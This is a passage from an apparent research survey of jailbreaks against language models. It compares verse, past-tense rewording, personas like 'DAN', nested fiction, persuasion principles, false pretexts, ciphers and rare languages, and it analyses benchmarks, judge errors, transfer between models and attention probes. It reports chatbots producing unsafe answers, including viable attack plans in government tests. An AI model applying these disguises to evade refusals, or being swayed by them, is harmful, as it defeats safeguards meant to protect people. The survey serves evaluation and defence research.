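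For Gemini 2.5 Pro, no rewording had a higher overall success rate than the original, but the five forms together succeeded on nearly twice as many requests as the original alone. On average across the models, one form succeeded on about 53% of the requests that worked in at least one of the five forms, and three forms succeeded on 85%. These percentages apply to this set of forms, and a set that included poems might need more forms to reach the same coverage.

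The last column counts requests that drew an unsafe answer in at least one of the five forms, so it has to be at least as high as the others. If the results for each form had been independent, it would have ranged from 26% to 58%, depending on the model. The actual figures were much lower because requests that drew an unsafe answer in one form tended to draw one in others, as some of the past-tense requests did over repeated attempts.

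A judge that reacts to wording could also have raised more false alarms for some forms of a request than for others. The researchers compared 185 of the judge's labels with a human annotator's and found strong agreement in English, Chinese and the mixture of the two, so a large error from language is unlikely, though only one person labelled the sample. Rewording also affected harmless requests. Depending on the model, between 6% and 18% of the 250 harmless prompts got an answer in their original wording and a refusal in at least one other form.

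### What a sound comparison needs

A test should use matched pairs of requests that ask for exactly the same thing in different styles. A tester comparing verse with plain requests can then count the pairs in which only the verse drew an unsafe answer and those in which only the plain request did. If verse makes no difference, the two counts should be about equal. These counts are more informative than overall rates, which can stay the same while many individual answers change.

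Both versions of a request also need the same number of attempts at the same temperature. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting success as a curve over the number of attempts, which would show whether a style makes many requests slightly more likely to succeed or a few requests certain to succeed. One attempt per version is also fair if there are enough pairs.

Researchers need to test the judge on the styles used in their experiment. Chouldechova and colleagues advise reporting the judge's errors separately for each model and each jailbreak, and *Style Over Substance* suggests publishing how often restyling an answer changes the judge's verdict. None of the paper's nine additions was in verse, so a study of poems would need its own check. Researchers could take one useful and one useless answer to the same request, write each in prose and in verse, and have people label all four without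 knowing the judge's verdicts. They would repeat this for enough requests to measure the judge's errors in each style.

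## Variation by subject compared with variation by form

A safety score usually averages over many harmful subjects but only one or two ways of asking. Its usefulness depends on whether the subject or the form of a request affects the results more. The verse study reported its results by hazard category, as did MLCommons for two jailbreak tests of its own, so a rough comparison is possible.

### Testing by hazard category

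Content-category testing sends a model plain requests on a range of harmful subjects and reports the share of unsafe answers for each subject. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test with 12 hazard categories, from violent crimes and weapons to defamation and unqualified medical or legal advice. The verse study used 1,200 of the test's public prompts, 100 per category. Half imitate an unskilled user and half a skilled one, but all are in ordinary prose.

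If a model gives few unsafe answers in every category, its refusal training evidently covers all 12 subjects. An overall average can't show this, because a model that gave unsafe answers to 30% of privacy prompts and 1% of prompts on each other subject would average about 3.4%.

The category results have limits too. A model that gives no unsafe answers to 100 prompts on a subject could still have a true failure rate of up to 3% on that subject, at 95% confidence. The categories also count equally, though some failures are far worse than others. Under the current AILuminate standard, detailed medical advice is acceptable with a disclaimer, so a missing disclaimer can count as much as instructions for a weapon. Maple and colleagues left specialized advice out of their jailbreak test because anyone who uses a jailbreak is already ignoring disclaimers.

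A low rate in all 12 categories is also weak evidence of how a model will respond to other ways of asking. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing v0.5 of the Jailbreak Benchmark from MLCommons*, graded 39 open-weight models on plain prompts and on jailbreak versions of them. On the jailbreak versions, 35 models received a lower grade on the five-step scale, and six of those fell two steps.

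### Subject and form in the verse study

The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers in each category for the prose prompts and the poems that Bisconti and colleagues tested. The last two columns give the rise in percentage points in MLCommons' own jailbreak tests.

| Hazard category | Prose (%) | Verse (%) | Rise in verse | Rise, MLCommons 2025 | Rise, MLCommons 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
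| Privacy | 8.07 | 52.78 | 44.7 | 21.3 | 2.9 |
| Non-violent crimes | 10.75 | 50.10 | 39.4 | 22.3 | 11.6 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 6.81 | 45.13 | 38.3 | 23.5 | 14.2 |
| Violent crimes | 9.01 | 46.61 | 37.6 | 19.3 | 15.1 |
| Intellectual property | 7.91 | 44.15 | 36.2 | 22.3 | 8.6 |
| Defamation | 12.36 | 48.41 | 36.1 | 23.3 | 8.3 |
| Specialized advice | 5.13 | 40.43 | 35.3 | 20.3 | not tested |
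| Sex-related crimes | 5.15 | 40.06 | 34.9 | 20.0 | 9.6 |
| Hate | 5.36 | 39.66 | 34.3 | 25.7 | 4.1 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 6.27 | 36.98 | 30.7 | 18.2 | 9.6 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 8.34 | 36.83 | 28.5 | 15.3 | 2.0 |
| Sexual content | 11.90 | 36.54 | 24.6 | 6.4 | −2.6 |
| All | 8.08 | 43.07 | 35.0 | 19.8 | 7.6 |

Switching from prose to verse made more difference than any change of subject. It raised the rate of unsafe responses by an average of 35 points, while the safest and least safe subjects were about 7 points apart in prose (5.13% and 12.36%) and about 16 points apart in verse (36.54% and 52.78%). Even the lowest rate in verse was about three times the highest in prose.

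The effect of form also depended heavily on which developer had trained the model. The averages for verse ranged from 5.24% for Anthropic to 72.04% for DeepSeek.

As a rough measure, form accounts for about 95% of the variance among the table's 24 prose and verse averages, and subject for about 3%. The other 2% arises because verse affected some subjects more than others. Among the nine developers' averages, form accounts for 54% of the variance, the developer for 30% and the interaction between the two for 16%.

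### Why this is not a full decomposition

The 95% figure describes averages. Each category's rate pools about 2,500 answers, from 25 models and 100 prompts, so it hides any differences between prompts on the same subject. Those differences can be large. Three of the hand-written poems in the verse study asked for help with manipulation, and they drew unsafe answers from 24%, 48% and 60% of the models.

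*Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) fitted a statistical model of jailbreak success that accounted for the target model, the attack strategy, the harmful scenario and whether the prompt included an image. It estimated the remaining variance in the log-odds of success as 3.67 between prompts and 0.43 between participants. A prompt one standard deviation above average therefore had about seven times the odds of success of an average prompt with the same strategy and scenario. To do the same analysis for verse, researchers would need the result for every combination of model, prompt and form, ideally with several answers for each.

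The shares also depend on which forms and subjects a study includes. The verse study compared only two forms, and its researchers chose verse because they expected it to work. Zhou and colleagues tested paraphrases, translations and indirect questions, and found that rewording hardly changed the average rate, so form would have had a small share there. Some of the 35-point rise in the verse study may also come from poems that asked for more than the original prompts did. Developers commonly train models to refuse requests on all 12 of the subjects. Including a subject that developers had overlooked would have widened the spread.

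How much rates appear to vary by subject also depends on how researchers group the subjects. Galisai and colleagues sorted the results of their humanities benchmark into three broad risks and found rates of 57.47% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, 56.46% for cyber offence and 54.71% for harmful manipulation. They took the narrow spread as a sign of a general failure. However, their manipulation group pools 12 of the 15 finer categories, including violent crimes and sexual content, and their cyber group contains only privacy and intellectual property. Four of the categories in the manipulation group had rates between 60% and 69%, so others must have been well below the group's average.

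### MLCommons' own jailbreaks

MLCommons starts with plain prompts, as the verse study did, but rewrites them with known jailbreak techniques. In the 2025 test, Goel and colleagues applied every technique to every prompt, and the rate rose from 20.11% to 39.93%. The verse study used this rise for comparison. Its discussion at one point gives the MLCommons rates as roughly 10% and 20%, but its table matches the original report.

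Comparing this 20-point rise with the 35 points for verse makes verse look relatively more effective than it may be in one respect, because the MLCommons figure is an average over many techniques, some of them weak. The least effective technique had almost no overall effect, but each of the others cut at least one model's share of safe answers by more than 30 points, so a single strong technique might have matched verse. On the other hand, MLCommons tested only open-weight models, while the verse study included closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic that resisted poems well and so lowered its average.

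The scoring differed as well. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that their judges were less likely to call a given answer unsafe, since only 8.08% of answers to plain prompts were rated unsafe. They may be right, but the two studies also tested different models, and safer models would also produce a low rate.

In a check against human labels, the MLCommons judge wrongly flagged 29.7% of safe answers. At that rate, it would have reported at least 29.7% of the answers to the plain prompts as unsafe, even if all of them had been safe. It reported 20.11%, so its false alarm rate must have been lower on those prompts. The check used answers to jailbreak versions of the prompts, which are harder to judge. If the judge also had a higher false alarm rate on the benchmark's jailbreak prompts than on its plain ones, part of the 20-point rise comes from scoring errors.

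Maple and colleagues (2026) found a smaller rise in unsafe answers, from 11.08% to 18.65%, on eight open-weight models. They warn against reading this as progress in safety, because the models, prompts, techniques and judges had all changed. The published error rates also don't fit the results, because the new judge's false-alarm rate of 37.9% was about twice the total rate of unsafe answers it reported under attack. The answers used to check the judge must have been harder to judge than the benchmark's, so the published error rates can't be used to correct the results.

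The 2026 test used the same models and judges for all its results, and form again made more difference than subject. Average rates ranged from 12.0% to 35.7% across types of attack, but only from 14.8% to 22.7% across subjects when attacks were used. Verse seems to have been at least as effective as a typical public jailbreak of 2025, but the evidence is not precise enough to rank it against the best ones.

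### Subjects that respond differently

Subject explains little of the average rise, but some subjects behave consistently. Sexual content had the smallest rise in all three tests in the table, and suicide and self-harm had the second smallest. The subjects with the largest rises varied more between tests. Privacy had the largest rise in the verse test but the third smallest in MLCommons' 2026 test, while hate had the largest rise in 2025 and one of the smaller ones in 2026.

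The high starting rate for sexual content only partly explains its small rise in verse. Verse multiplied the odds of an unsafe answer, a measure less sensitive to the starting rate, by about four for sexual content and nearly thirteen for privacy.

The success of past-tense questions also varied by subject. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that they almost always worked on most models for hacking, economic harm, fraud and government decisions, but less often for harassment, disinformation and sexual content.

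The differences were larger still in the stories that Bisconti and colleagues asked models to analyse. The table compares these stories with the hand-written poems, averaging the published rates for the poems in each area. "Loss of control" covers requests such as helping an AI system copy itself.

| Area | Unsafe answers to poems (%) | Unsafe answers to stories (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | 78 | 89.7 |
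| Loss of control | 68 | 46.2 |
| CBRN weapons | 53 | 51.5 |
| Harmful manipulation | 44 | 95.0 |

Manipulation had the lowest success rate in verse and the highest in stories, even though 25 of the 26 models were the same. Some of this reversal may come from the particular requests, since there were only 20 poems and 40 stories across four areas. The manipulation figure for verse is based on three poems, one of which worked on only 24% of the models.

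### Telltale words

Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that requests about harassment, disinformation and sex contain more words that mark them as harmful, so a model can still refuse correctly after the tense changes. If so, models should also readily refuse plain requests on these subjects. Verse should remove much of that protection because it tends to replace explicit words with imagery.

Sexual content fits neither prediction. It had the highest unsafe rate for plain prompts in both MLCommons tests and the second-highest for prose in the verse study, yet verse raised its rate the least. The past-tense study drew its prompts from a different collection, so telltale words may have mattered there, but they don't explain the results on AILuminate prompts.

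### Methods and pieces of writing

Another possibility is that success depends on the kind of answer the user wants. *Activation-Guided Local Editing for Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) tested a method that uses a model's internal activity to guide the rewording of requests. Requests about hacking succeeded 97.5% of the time on one model and 100% on the other five. Requests about misinformation and harassment succeeded less than 45% of the time on all but one model. The paper attributes the difference to specificity, because requests with concrete details about how to carry out an act succeeded more often than vague ones.

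This seems to contradict Andriushchenko and Flammarion's finding that very specific requests, such as one for a particular poem, were harder to jailbreak. But the two papers use "specific" in different senses, and both results make sense if what matters is whether the request is for a method or a piece of writing. A past-tense question can still ask how to do something, which is usually what a hacker wants to know, but it is poorly suited to requesting a finished message, which a harasser may want.

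A request in verse can ask for either kind of answer, so the difference should be smaller for verse than for the past tense. Maple and colleagues list five categories in which the harmful output is the content itself: hate, defamation, intellectual property, privacy and sexual content. In the verse study, these rose by an average of 35.2 points and the other seven by 35.0. The two groups also rose equally in MLCommons' 2025 test, by about 20 points each. In the 2026 test, the five content categories rose by only 4 points and the others by 10, so the two groups don't rise equally under every set of jailbreaks. Still, the verse result suggests that the past tense did badly on some subjects because the grammar suited them poorly, rather than because models had stronger safeguards on those subjects.

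The same idea may explain why manipulation requests succeeded so often in stories. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that deceiving someone fits into a plot more easily than a technical procedure does. The idea could also explain the results for sexual content in verse, if models tend to answer a suggestive poem with a romantic but inexplicit one. Nobody has tested that, and the published rates don't show what the safe answers looked like.

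### Heavier training on some subjects

Bisconti and colleagues also suggest that CBRN requests succeeded less often than manipulation requests in their stories because developers train models more intensively to refuse them. The similar CBRN rates for poems and stories, at 53% and 51.5%, are compatible with this explanation, but the AILuminate results are not. In the verse study, the rate for weapons requests rose by 38.3 points, more than the average, and in MLCommons' 2026 test it had the second-largest rise, from 3.65% to 17.85%. If developers did train models more heavily to refuse weapons requests, much of that training evidently failed to carry over to the new forms.

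Maple and colleagues argue that such subjects should show a large rise, because a jailbreak has the most refusals to get around where models refuse most plain requests. In their data, the correlation between a category's starting rate and its rise is about −0.9. Part of that may be chance, because a category that starts low by luck will tend to show a larger rise. Each starting rate comes from 192 answers, and the lowest, for violent crimes, rests on three unsafe ones. In the verse study, which had far more answers per category, the correlation is only about −0.1.

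Results for individual models give the training explanation more support. In the humanities benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no unsafe answers to disguised weapons requests, though their overall rates of unsafe answers were 15.6% and 9.2%. DeepSeek V3.2 gave unsafe answers to 90.7% of the weapons requests and 74.5% overall. Ten of the 11 models with the lowest overall rates did better on weapons than on the benchmark as a whole, while 17 of the other 20 did worse.

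The average for weapons therefore combines two opposite patterns. Some developers seem to have protected their models against weapons requests even when the form changes, through training or a separate filter, while many others have not. The zero rates for the two Claude models come from only about 45 prompts each, so the true rates could be as high as 6%.

A test of newer models also found large differences between developers on the most dangerous subjects. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the research organization FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would need to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It found no universal jailbreak for less than about $14,000 on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, and the cost on Grok's weakest subject was $24.

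## How style differs from role-play, persuasion and encoding

Style, role-play, persuasion and encoding are different ways to pursue the same goal, such as getting the forbidden sponge recipe. Role-play changes who the model is supposed to be, as when the user asks it to answer as Odile the pastry chef. Persuasion gives the model a reason to comply, such as the user's claim to teach at a cookery school. Encoding hides the words by putting the request in code, and style changes how the user asks, for example by using verse.

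The methods also differ in what they do to the original request. Role-play and persuasion usually add a persona or a reason around a plain request, and deleting the addition leaves a request such as "Give me a recipe for a sponge cake". Encoding and style change the request itself. Encoding follows a fixed rule, so reversing the rule recovers the exact original words. No rule recovers the original request from a poem, and two readers may disagree about what the writer wants.

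| Family | What changes | What stays fixed | Main failure mode | How recognisable to a filter | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | The model's supposed identity and rules | The goal, often in plain words | Competing objectives | High for famous personas, lower for new ones | Uncertain; the character's voice may replace some detail |
| Persuasion and pretext | The apparent reason for asking, or the person asking | The goal, usually in plain words | Competing objectives | Low when the reason is plausible | Probably small, since the question is still plain |
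| Encoding and rare languages | The characters or the language | The goal, exactly in a cipher and closely in a good translation | Mismatched generalization | High for ciphers, low for languages | Often a large loss of quality |
| Style | Tense, tone, genre or register | The goal, if the rewrite is faithful | Mismatched generalization | Low for fluent prose; verse is easy to spot, but most poems are harmless | Varies from vague background to usable instructions |

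The entries on filters and answer quality are rough judgements, because the evidence comes from separate experiments on different models.

### Personas and stories within stories

The best-known persona is "DAN", short for "do anything now", a character with no restrictions that users tell a model to play. The US Government Accountability Office wrote in a December 2025 briefing on malicious uses of AI that developers have programmed their systems to stop DAN, but that role-play can still succeed, particularly in combination with other techniques. Users can keep inventing new characters after a developer trains a model to refuse a famous one.

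Personas can also be generated automatically. *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (2025) used a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly varies its most successful candidates, to develop personas that models would refuse less often. One persona developed on GPT-4o mini cut refusals by 70% on GPT-4o and by 50% on Qwen2.5-14B. Fewer refusals may not mean more harmful answers, since a model can play a character without giving any useful help. But adding the personas to an existing persuasion method also raised its attack success rate by 10% to 30%, depending on the model, so the personas had an effect beyond that of persuasion alone.

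Nested fiction puts one story inside another. For example, a request for a cake recipe might have the model play Odile, who is writing a novel in which the heroine tells an apprentice how a baker makes her sponge. This is role-play because the model speaks as Odile, and narrative because the recipe is part of a scene. Each layer makes the instructions look more like a character's words and less like advice to the user.

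Style can replace role-play or make it more effective. In Luo and colleagues' study, a nested story and a persona each worked better when combined with fan fiction.

### Seven kinds of persuasion

To test persuasion separately from style, researchers need two prompts that sound alike, only one of which gives the model a reason to comply. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, wrote such pairs for seven principles of human influence described by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a member of the team. The prompts in each pair were similar in length, tone and context. If the request were for a cake recipe, the authority pair would have a celebrated pastry chef ask for it in one prompt and a stranger in the other.

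The researchers tested three reasoning models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. In every conversation, they asked for instructions for making one of six regulated substances. They ran 500 conversations for each combination of model, substance, principle and version, or 126,000 in total. A judge model rated each answer as no, partial or full compliance, and its ratings agreed fairly well with those of two human raters.

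Persuasion raised overall compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant.

| Principle | What the persuasive version adds | Control (%) | Persuasive version (%) | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | An easier request first | 47 | 83 | 36 |
| Unity | A personal bond with the person asking | 23 | 45 | 22 |
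| Social proof | A claim that others commonly do the same | 57 | 76 | 19 |
| Authority | A famous expert as the person asking | 25 | 35 | 10 |
| Scarcity | A sign that time is running out | 54 | 63 | 9 |
| Liking | Praise | 19 | 26 | 7 |
| Reciprocity | A favour already done | 24 | 31 | 7 |

The control rates for harmful requests are high by design. The researchers ran a pilot and kept only substances that the models sometimes refused to explain and sometimes explained. Persuasion might do much less for a request that a model always refuses.

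Compliance varied more among the control prompts than between any control and its persuasive version, ranging from 19% to 57% even though the controls asked about the same substances. Judging by the examples that Meincke and colleagues print, the commitment control was a bare question without a setting, and the models complied 47% of the time. Four of the seven persuasive prompts had lower compliance than that, including those that used flattery and a famous expert. The experiment therefore shows that a persuasive cue raises compliance within a given setting, but not that an attacker who uses the cue will do better than one who simply asks.

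The control for social proof had the highest rate, and it already described the subject as common in university courses. That description appears in both versions, but it is itself a reason to comply. Neutral prompts about sensitive subjects are hard to write because almost any context hints at who is asking and why.

Commitment had the largest effect, but it took two messages, because the user sent the real request only after the model had answered an easier one. The other six principles produced an average rise of about 12 points. Attackers can also use commitment over a longer conversation. GAO's 2025 briefing describes a technique called Crescendo, in which the user moves towards a harmful goal through small steps that each look harmless.

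The team's preliminary study, *Call Me A Jerk* (2025), found a much larger effect. Persuasion raised GPT-4o mini's compliance from about 33% to 72% over 28,000 conversations. That model was smaller, did not reason before answering, and had the easier task of insulting the user. Because of these differences, the smaller rise in 2026 isn't good evidence that reasoning protects a model. Some of the newer models detected the tactics, and one wrote in its reasoning that the user was trying to "butter me up".

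### False pretexts and the GAO tests

A pretext is a false claim about who is asking or why. Suppose the developer of the cake model allows it to give recipes to cookery teachers. If a user claims to be a teacher, the model should answer only if the claim is true, which it usually can't check. A user who gets a recipe by lying has deceived the model, but the model may have applied its rule correctly to what it was told.

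Rewriting a request as verse adds no claim about the user. A model that refuses the plain request but answers a poem that faithfully restates it has made opposite decisions with the same information about the user. Better refusal training could in principle remove that inconsistency, but it could not enable the model to check whether a user really teaches cookery.

Undercover tests by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) illustrate how deception can work against commercial chatbots, though they don't isolate its effect. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, describes tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok from that spring. Two of the platforms gave investigators information for an attack on people, and the other two gave information for an attack on the electrical grid, each in less than 12 hours. GAO judged the information viable after research, surveillance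 and interviews with experts.

The safeguards on every platform reacted by refusing, removing information or suspending an account. The investigators got past them with what GAO calls "common safeguard-bypassing techniques". GAO has not disclosed the prompts, so outsiders can't tell how much the investigators relied on false reasons, personas or persistence. The investigators hid who they were, so the tests were closer to pretext than to style, but the answers came from conversations rather than a single disguised prompt.

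The tests also can't rank the four companies. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that GAO ran one test per model and did not reveal which model received which scenario. All four companies said their products had improved since the tests.

Most of the individual replies may have been safe. FedScoop reported that one company reviewed more than 300 of GAO's prompts and found that about a third had drawn harmless answers, a third had been refused and a third had been redirected towards something less harmful. The investigators still got what they wanted, so a success rate calculated over single replies would have made the safeguards look much stronger than they were against a persistent user.

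Markus Brinsa, a technology executive, describes the method in more detail in his commentary *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (2026). He says the investigators began with prewritten prompts from published work. When all of these failed, they improvised follow-ups based on each system's replies. If he is right, the result resembles Franco's finding that fixed disguises rarely worked on recent Claude models, while persuasive rewordings written for each request worked more often.

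Kevin Walsh, a GAO official, said that working out the motive behind a question is beyond current technology. That is a fair description when a user hides a harmful purpose behind a believable one, but it is too strong when the purpose is obvious, since the platforms refused many of the prompts.

### Ciphers and rare languages

Encoding preserves the goal better than verse does, but it makes the task harder for the model. The model has to decode the request before it can answer, and sometimes encode the answer as well, and it can lose detail at each step.

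*Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) describes a general trade-off in which jailbreaks that make a model more willing to help usually make its help worse. Rare languages are a clear example. When Nguyen and colleagues and Souly and colleagues tested translated requests, the models mostly gave useless answers. Those models were small or older, and the quality of answers should drop less in a model that knows the language better.

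A low-resource language, meaning one with little text available for training, also differs from a cipher in that people use it for ordinary communication. A Hausa speaker who asks for a recipe in Hausa is hiding nothing. If a model refuses a request in English but complies in Hausa, an English speaker could exploit the gap with translation software, but ordinary Hausa speakers also get weaker protection. Tests in low-resource languages therefore measure how evenly a developer has trained a model across languages, as well as how easily an attacker can disguise a request.

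Ciphers are easy to spot because they don't look like ordinary writing. A filter can flag a block of code-like text without decoding it, though it will also stop some legitimate technical work. The same approach would fail for a language with millions of speakers and for most changes of style, because these also appear in ordinary requests. A harmful request put in the past tense, for example, can look like a normal question about history. In 2024, the filter on OpenAI's o1 models let most past-tense requests through.

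### Which jailbreaks carry over between models

An attacker can develop a jailbreak on a model that anyone can download and then use the jailbreak against a commercial one. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied when this works. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and sent the resulting 10,329 prompts to 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, collecting ten answers to each.

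They measured a jailbreak's strength on one model by its average StrongREJECT score over the ten answers. They counted it as successful on another model if at least one of ten answers from that model scored 0.5 or higher. To compare two models, they gave both 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded which prompts each model represented internally as most alike. Two models count as similar if they group the prompts in much the same way.

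A jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on another, and did so reliably when the two models were very similar. Some dissimilar pairs also shared many weaknesses, so similarity was sufficient for transfer but not necessary. Angell and colleagues then trained three models to imitate three others' answers to harmless requests. In one pair, this raised the similarity score from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the imitator then worked better on the model it had imitated. The imitators were not trained on the other models' answers to harmful requests, so they apparently acquired shared weaknesses along with ordinary habits of language.

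This suggests that a jailbreak in ordinary language should carry over more easily than one that depends on a peculiarity of a single model. Results from several other experiments point the same way:

- Personas developed on GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o also reduced refusals on models from other developers.
- The seven persuasion principles raised compliance on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.
- Verse raised the rate of unsafe answers for nearly every model that Bisconti and colleagues tested.
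- Base64 worked on GPT-4 but not on GPT-3.5 Turbo, because success depended on the ability to decode it.
- Optimized strings of characters worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo but hardly ever on GPT-4o, while past-tense questions worked on both.

The experiments used different requests and judges, so they support a rough division between natural-language disguises and technical ones, but not a ranking of personas, persuasion and style. A jailbreak can also work on many models without working equally well on all of them. Poems, for example, worked far better on DeepSeek's models than on Anthropic's.

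### Where the families overlap

Many jailbreaks belong to more than one family. A poem implies a creative setting even though it doesn't tell the model to play a poet, and a model may respond to it as literature. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that larger models attend too closely to a poem's literary demands, which would be a case of competing objectives. The same poem may also succeed because its wording is unfamiliar, which would be mismatched generalization.

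A request in the past tense can imply a pretext without stating it. For example, a question about the 1950s can sound like a historian's even if the user never claims to be one. The compassionate tone in Panda and Rai's study was closer still to persuasion, because it openly gave the model a reason to help.

Persuasion experiments can also involve role-play and style. Several of Meincke and colleagues' prompts, including controls, cast the model as a student in a scene. The scarcity pair put the request in a format meant for software, and the model complied with even the control more often (54%) than with the bare question (47%). These features don't undermine the measured effect of persuasion, because both prompts in a pair shared them, but some of the variation between the controls may come from the persona or the format.

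Labelling a mixed jailbreak by its most striking feature can misidentify why it works. Xu separated classical Chinese from the roles, scenarios and pretexts used with it, and found that these additions accounted for nearly all of the strong effect attributed to the language. A similar test for poetry would compare a prose request with a poem, each with and without the same added persona or reason. The poem's advantage over prose without those additions would be the best estimate of what verse contributes by itself.

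## Why a change of style weakens refusal

Researchers have proposed three explanations for why a change of style weakens refusal, and more than one may apply to the same jailbreak.

One explanation is a coverage gap, meaning that the developer's refusal examples never included the style. This is Wei and colleagues' mismatched generalization, applied to style. Another is that the model may have learned to refuse requests containing trigger words such as "cake" and "recipe", and a poem about butter, sugar and a cold bowl can avoid both. A third is learned compliance. Developers train models on huge numbers of harmless requests paired with helpful answers. If many of those requests begin "Create a list of", a model may learn to help whenever a request begins that way.

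| Explanation | What should restore refusal | Which styles should work best |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage gap | Refusal examples in the new style | Styles missing from the refusal examples |
| Trigger words | Putting the explicit words back | Styles that replace the most vocabulary |
| Learned compliance | Fewer harmless examples in that style, or refusals to balance them | Styles common in harmless training data |

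A coverage gap and learned compliance are hard to tell apart by adding refusal examples in the missing style, because that should help in both cases. A better test is to train on many harmless list requests. If models learn compliance from style, harmful list requests should then succeed more often than harmful requests in other styles. A coverage gap alone gives no reason to expect that difference.

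### Gaps in refusal training

Klerings and colleagues' experiment provides the clearest evidence for a coverage gap. Refusal examples in a mixture of grammatical forms closed most of the gap left by examples written only as commands.

The same experiment shows that the coverage of refusal examples can't be the whole explanation. Before the researchers added any refusal examples, past-tense questions already succeeded far more often than commands (86% against 38%). The model may have learned to answer questions more readily than commands, either from pretraining or from its harmless examples.

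In *ASGuard*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) tried to fill the coverage gap for the past tense by fine-tuning four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When 30% of the fine-tuning examples were refusals of past-tense requests, the success rate of past-tense jailbreaks fell from 28–51%, depending on the model, to 0–8%. However, the models also began refusing 80–99% of a set of difficult harmless prompts, so they may have learned to refuse almost anything that looked suspicious. If so, the lower success rate is weak evidence of a coverage gap. When only 5% of the examples were past-tense refusals, the success rate fell to zero on Gemma 2 9B but only from 51% to 47% on Qwen2.5 7B.

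### Words that trigger refusal

Overrefusal of everyday requests, as with the "cake of soap", is evidence that a single word can affect whether a model refuses. Removing such words from a harmful request might therefore prevent a refusal.

Sorokoletova and colleagues tested this idea on Qwen3-14B while looking for the feature that makes verse work as a jailbreak. In 30 pairs of prose requests and poems, they changed one poetic device at a time, removing it from poems that had drawn unsafe answers and adding it to prose that had drawn safe ones. The devices included alliteration, unusual word order, rhyme, metre, stanza form and imagery. They then tried several devices together.

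No single device was decisive. Adding or removing one changed the safety label of the answer about 16% of the time on average. Removing rhyme moved 5 of the 30 poems towards refusal, while adding it to the prose produced unsafe answers to 7 of 30 requests that the model had refused. In those seven cases, the wording mattered rather than the rhyme itself. The researchers had replaced explicit words with milder synonyms to make the lines rhyme, as a writer might replace "cake" with "delight" to rhyme with "tonight".

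The researchers also tested vocabulary directly. In one version, they moved the harmful terms from each prose request into the matching poem. In another, they substituted fairly neutral terms. Only moving the harmful terms consistently changed whether the answer was safe.

Sorokoletova and colleagues also followed one request, written as a poem, through a long series of edits. The poem still bypassed the model's refusal after losing several metrical devices, and the model gave a safe answer only when almost nothing poetic remained. Adding or removing purely figurative language made no difference, nor did removing technical terms. They conclude that literary jailbreaks combine accumulated stylistic oddities with softer vocabulary.

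The evidence for softer vocabulary is better than the evidence for accumulation, which rests largely on examples like this one. But the paper doesn't report how many answers changed in the vocabulary test, so the size of the effect is unknown. Some of the 16% average may also come from rewording itself, since Zhou and colleagues' rewordings turned some safe answers into unsafe ones without any poetic devices. Changing a poem's wording while keeping its devices would show how much change to expect from rewording alone.

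When an explicit word is restored to a request, the model may refuse because it can now tell what the user wants, so the vocabulary result doesn't prove that models react to words alone. Researchers could test this by putting the same words into harmless poems. A model that reacts to the words themselves should refuse many of those poems too.

Trigger words are also a poor explanation for the past-tense results. The question "How did people bake sponge cakes in the 1950s?" still contains "bake" and "sponge cakes", yet rewordings of this kind often worked on GPT-4o. Some may also have softened the vocabulary, but changing the tense doesn't require that.

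### What attention shows about verse

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, giving different weights to the tokens that came before. These weights are called attention, and each layer of the model has its own set of attention heads that calculate them. Sorokoletova and colleagues used attention to examine whether Qwen3-14B processes verse differently from prose, and whether that difference predicts unsafe answers.

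The model has 40 layers with 40 heads each, so it produces 1,600 sets of weights for every token it writes. The researchers recorded them for the first 50 tokens of each answer and reduced them to 72 numbers in four steps:

1. For each token in the prompt, they kept only the largest weight that any head in a layer gave it.
2. They divided the 50 tokens of the answer into three phases: early, middle and late.
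3. They sorted the 40 layers into four groups that behaved similarly.
4. They sorted the words and punctuation of the prompt into six kinds: figurative language, harmful content, scene-setting, technical language, function words such as "the" and "of", and punctuation.

There are 72 numbers, one for each combination of three phases of the answer, four groups of layers and six kinds of text. Each number is the average attention from that phase to that kind of text in those layers. For example, one is the average attention from the start of an answer to figurative language in layers 5 and 6.

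The researchers then trained probes on these numbers. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something about a prompt or answer from a model's internal activity. If its predictions are accurate on examples it wasn't trained on, the activity contains information about what it predicts. The probe can't show that the model uses this information to produce its answer.

| What the probe had to predict | Accuracy |
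|---|---|
| Whether the prompt was verse or prose | 98.5% |
| Whether the answer to a prose prompt was safe | 67.3% |
| Whether the answer to a poem was safe | 65.8% |

The two safety results are only slightly better than guessing. About 53% of the answers to poems were safe, so a probe that always predicted "safe" would have been right that often. More complex classifiers did no better at predicting safety, which suggests that the 72 numbers don't contain much more information about safety.

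According to Sorokoletova and colleagues, the high accuracy for verse shows that the jailbreak doesn't depend on the model failing to recognize a poem. This is compatible with a coverage gap, since a model can recognize verse without having learned to refuse harmful requests written in it. It also fits the trigger-word explanation, because a model that recognizes a poem may still fail to interpret its metaphors.

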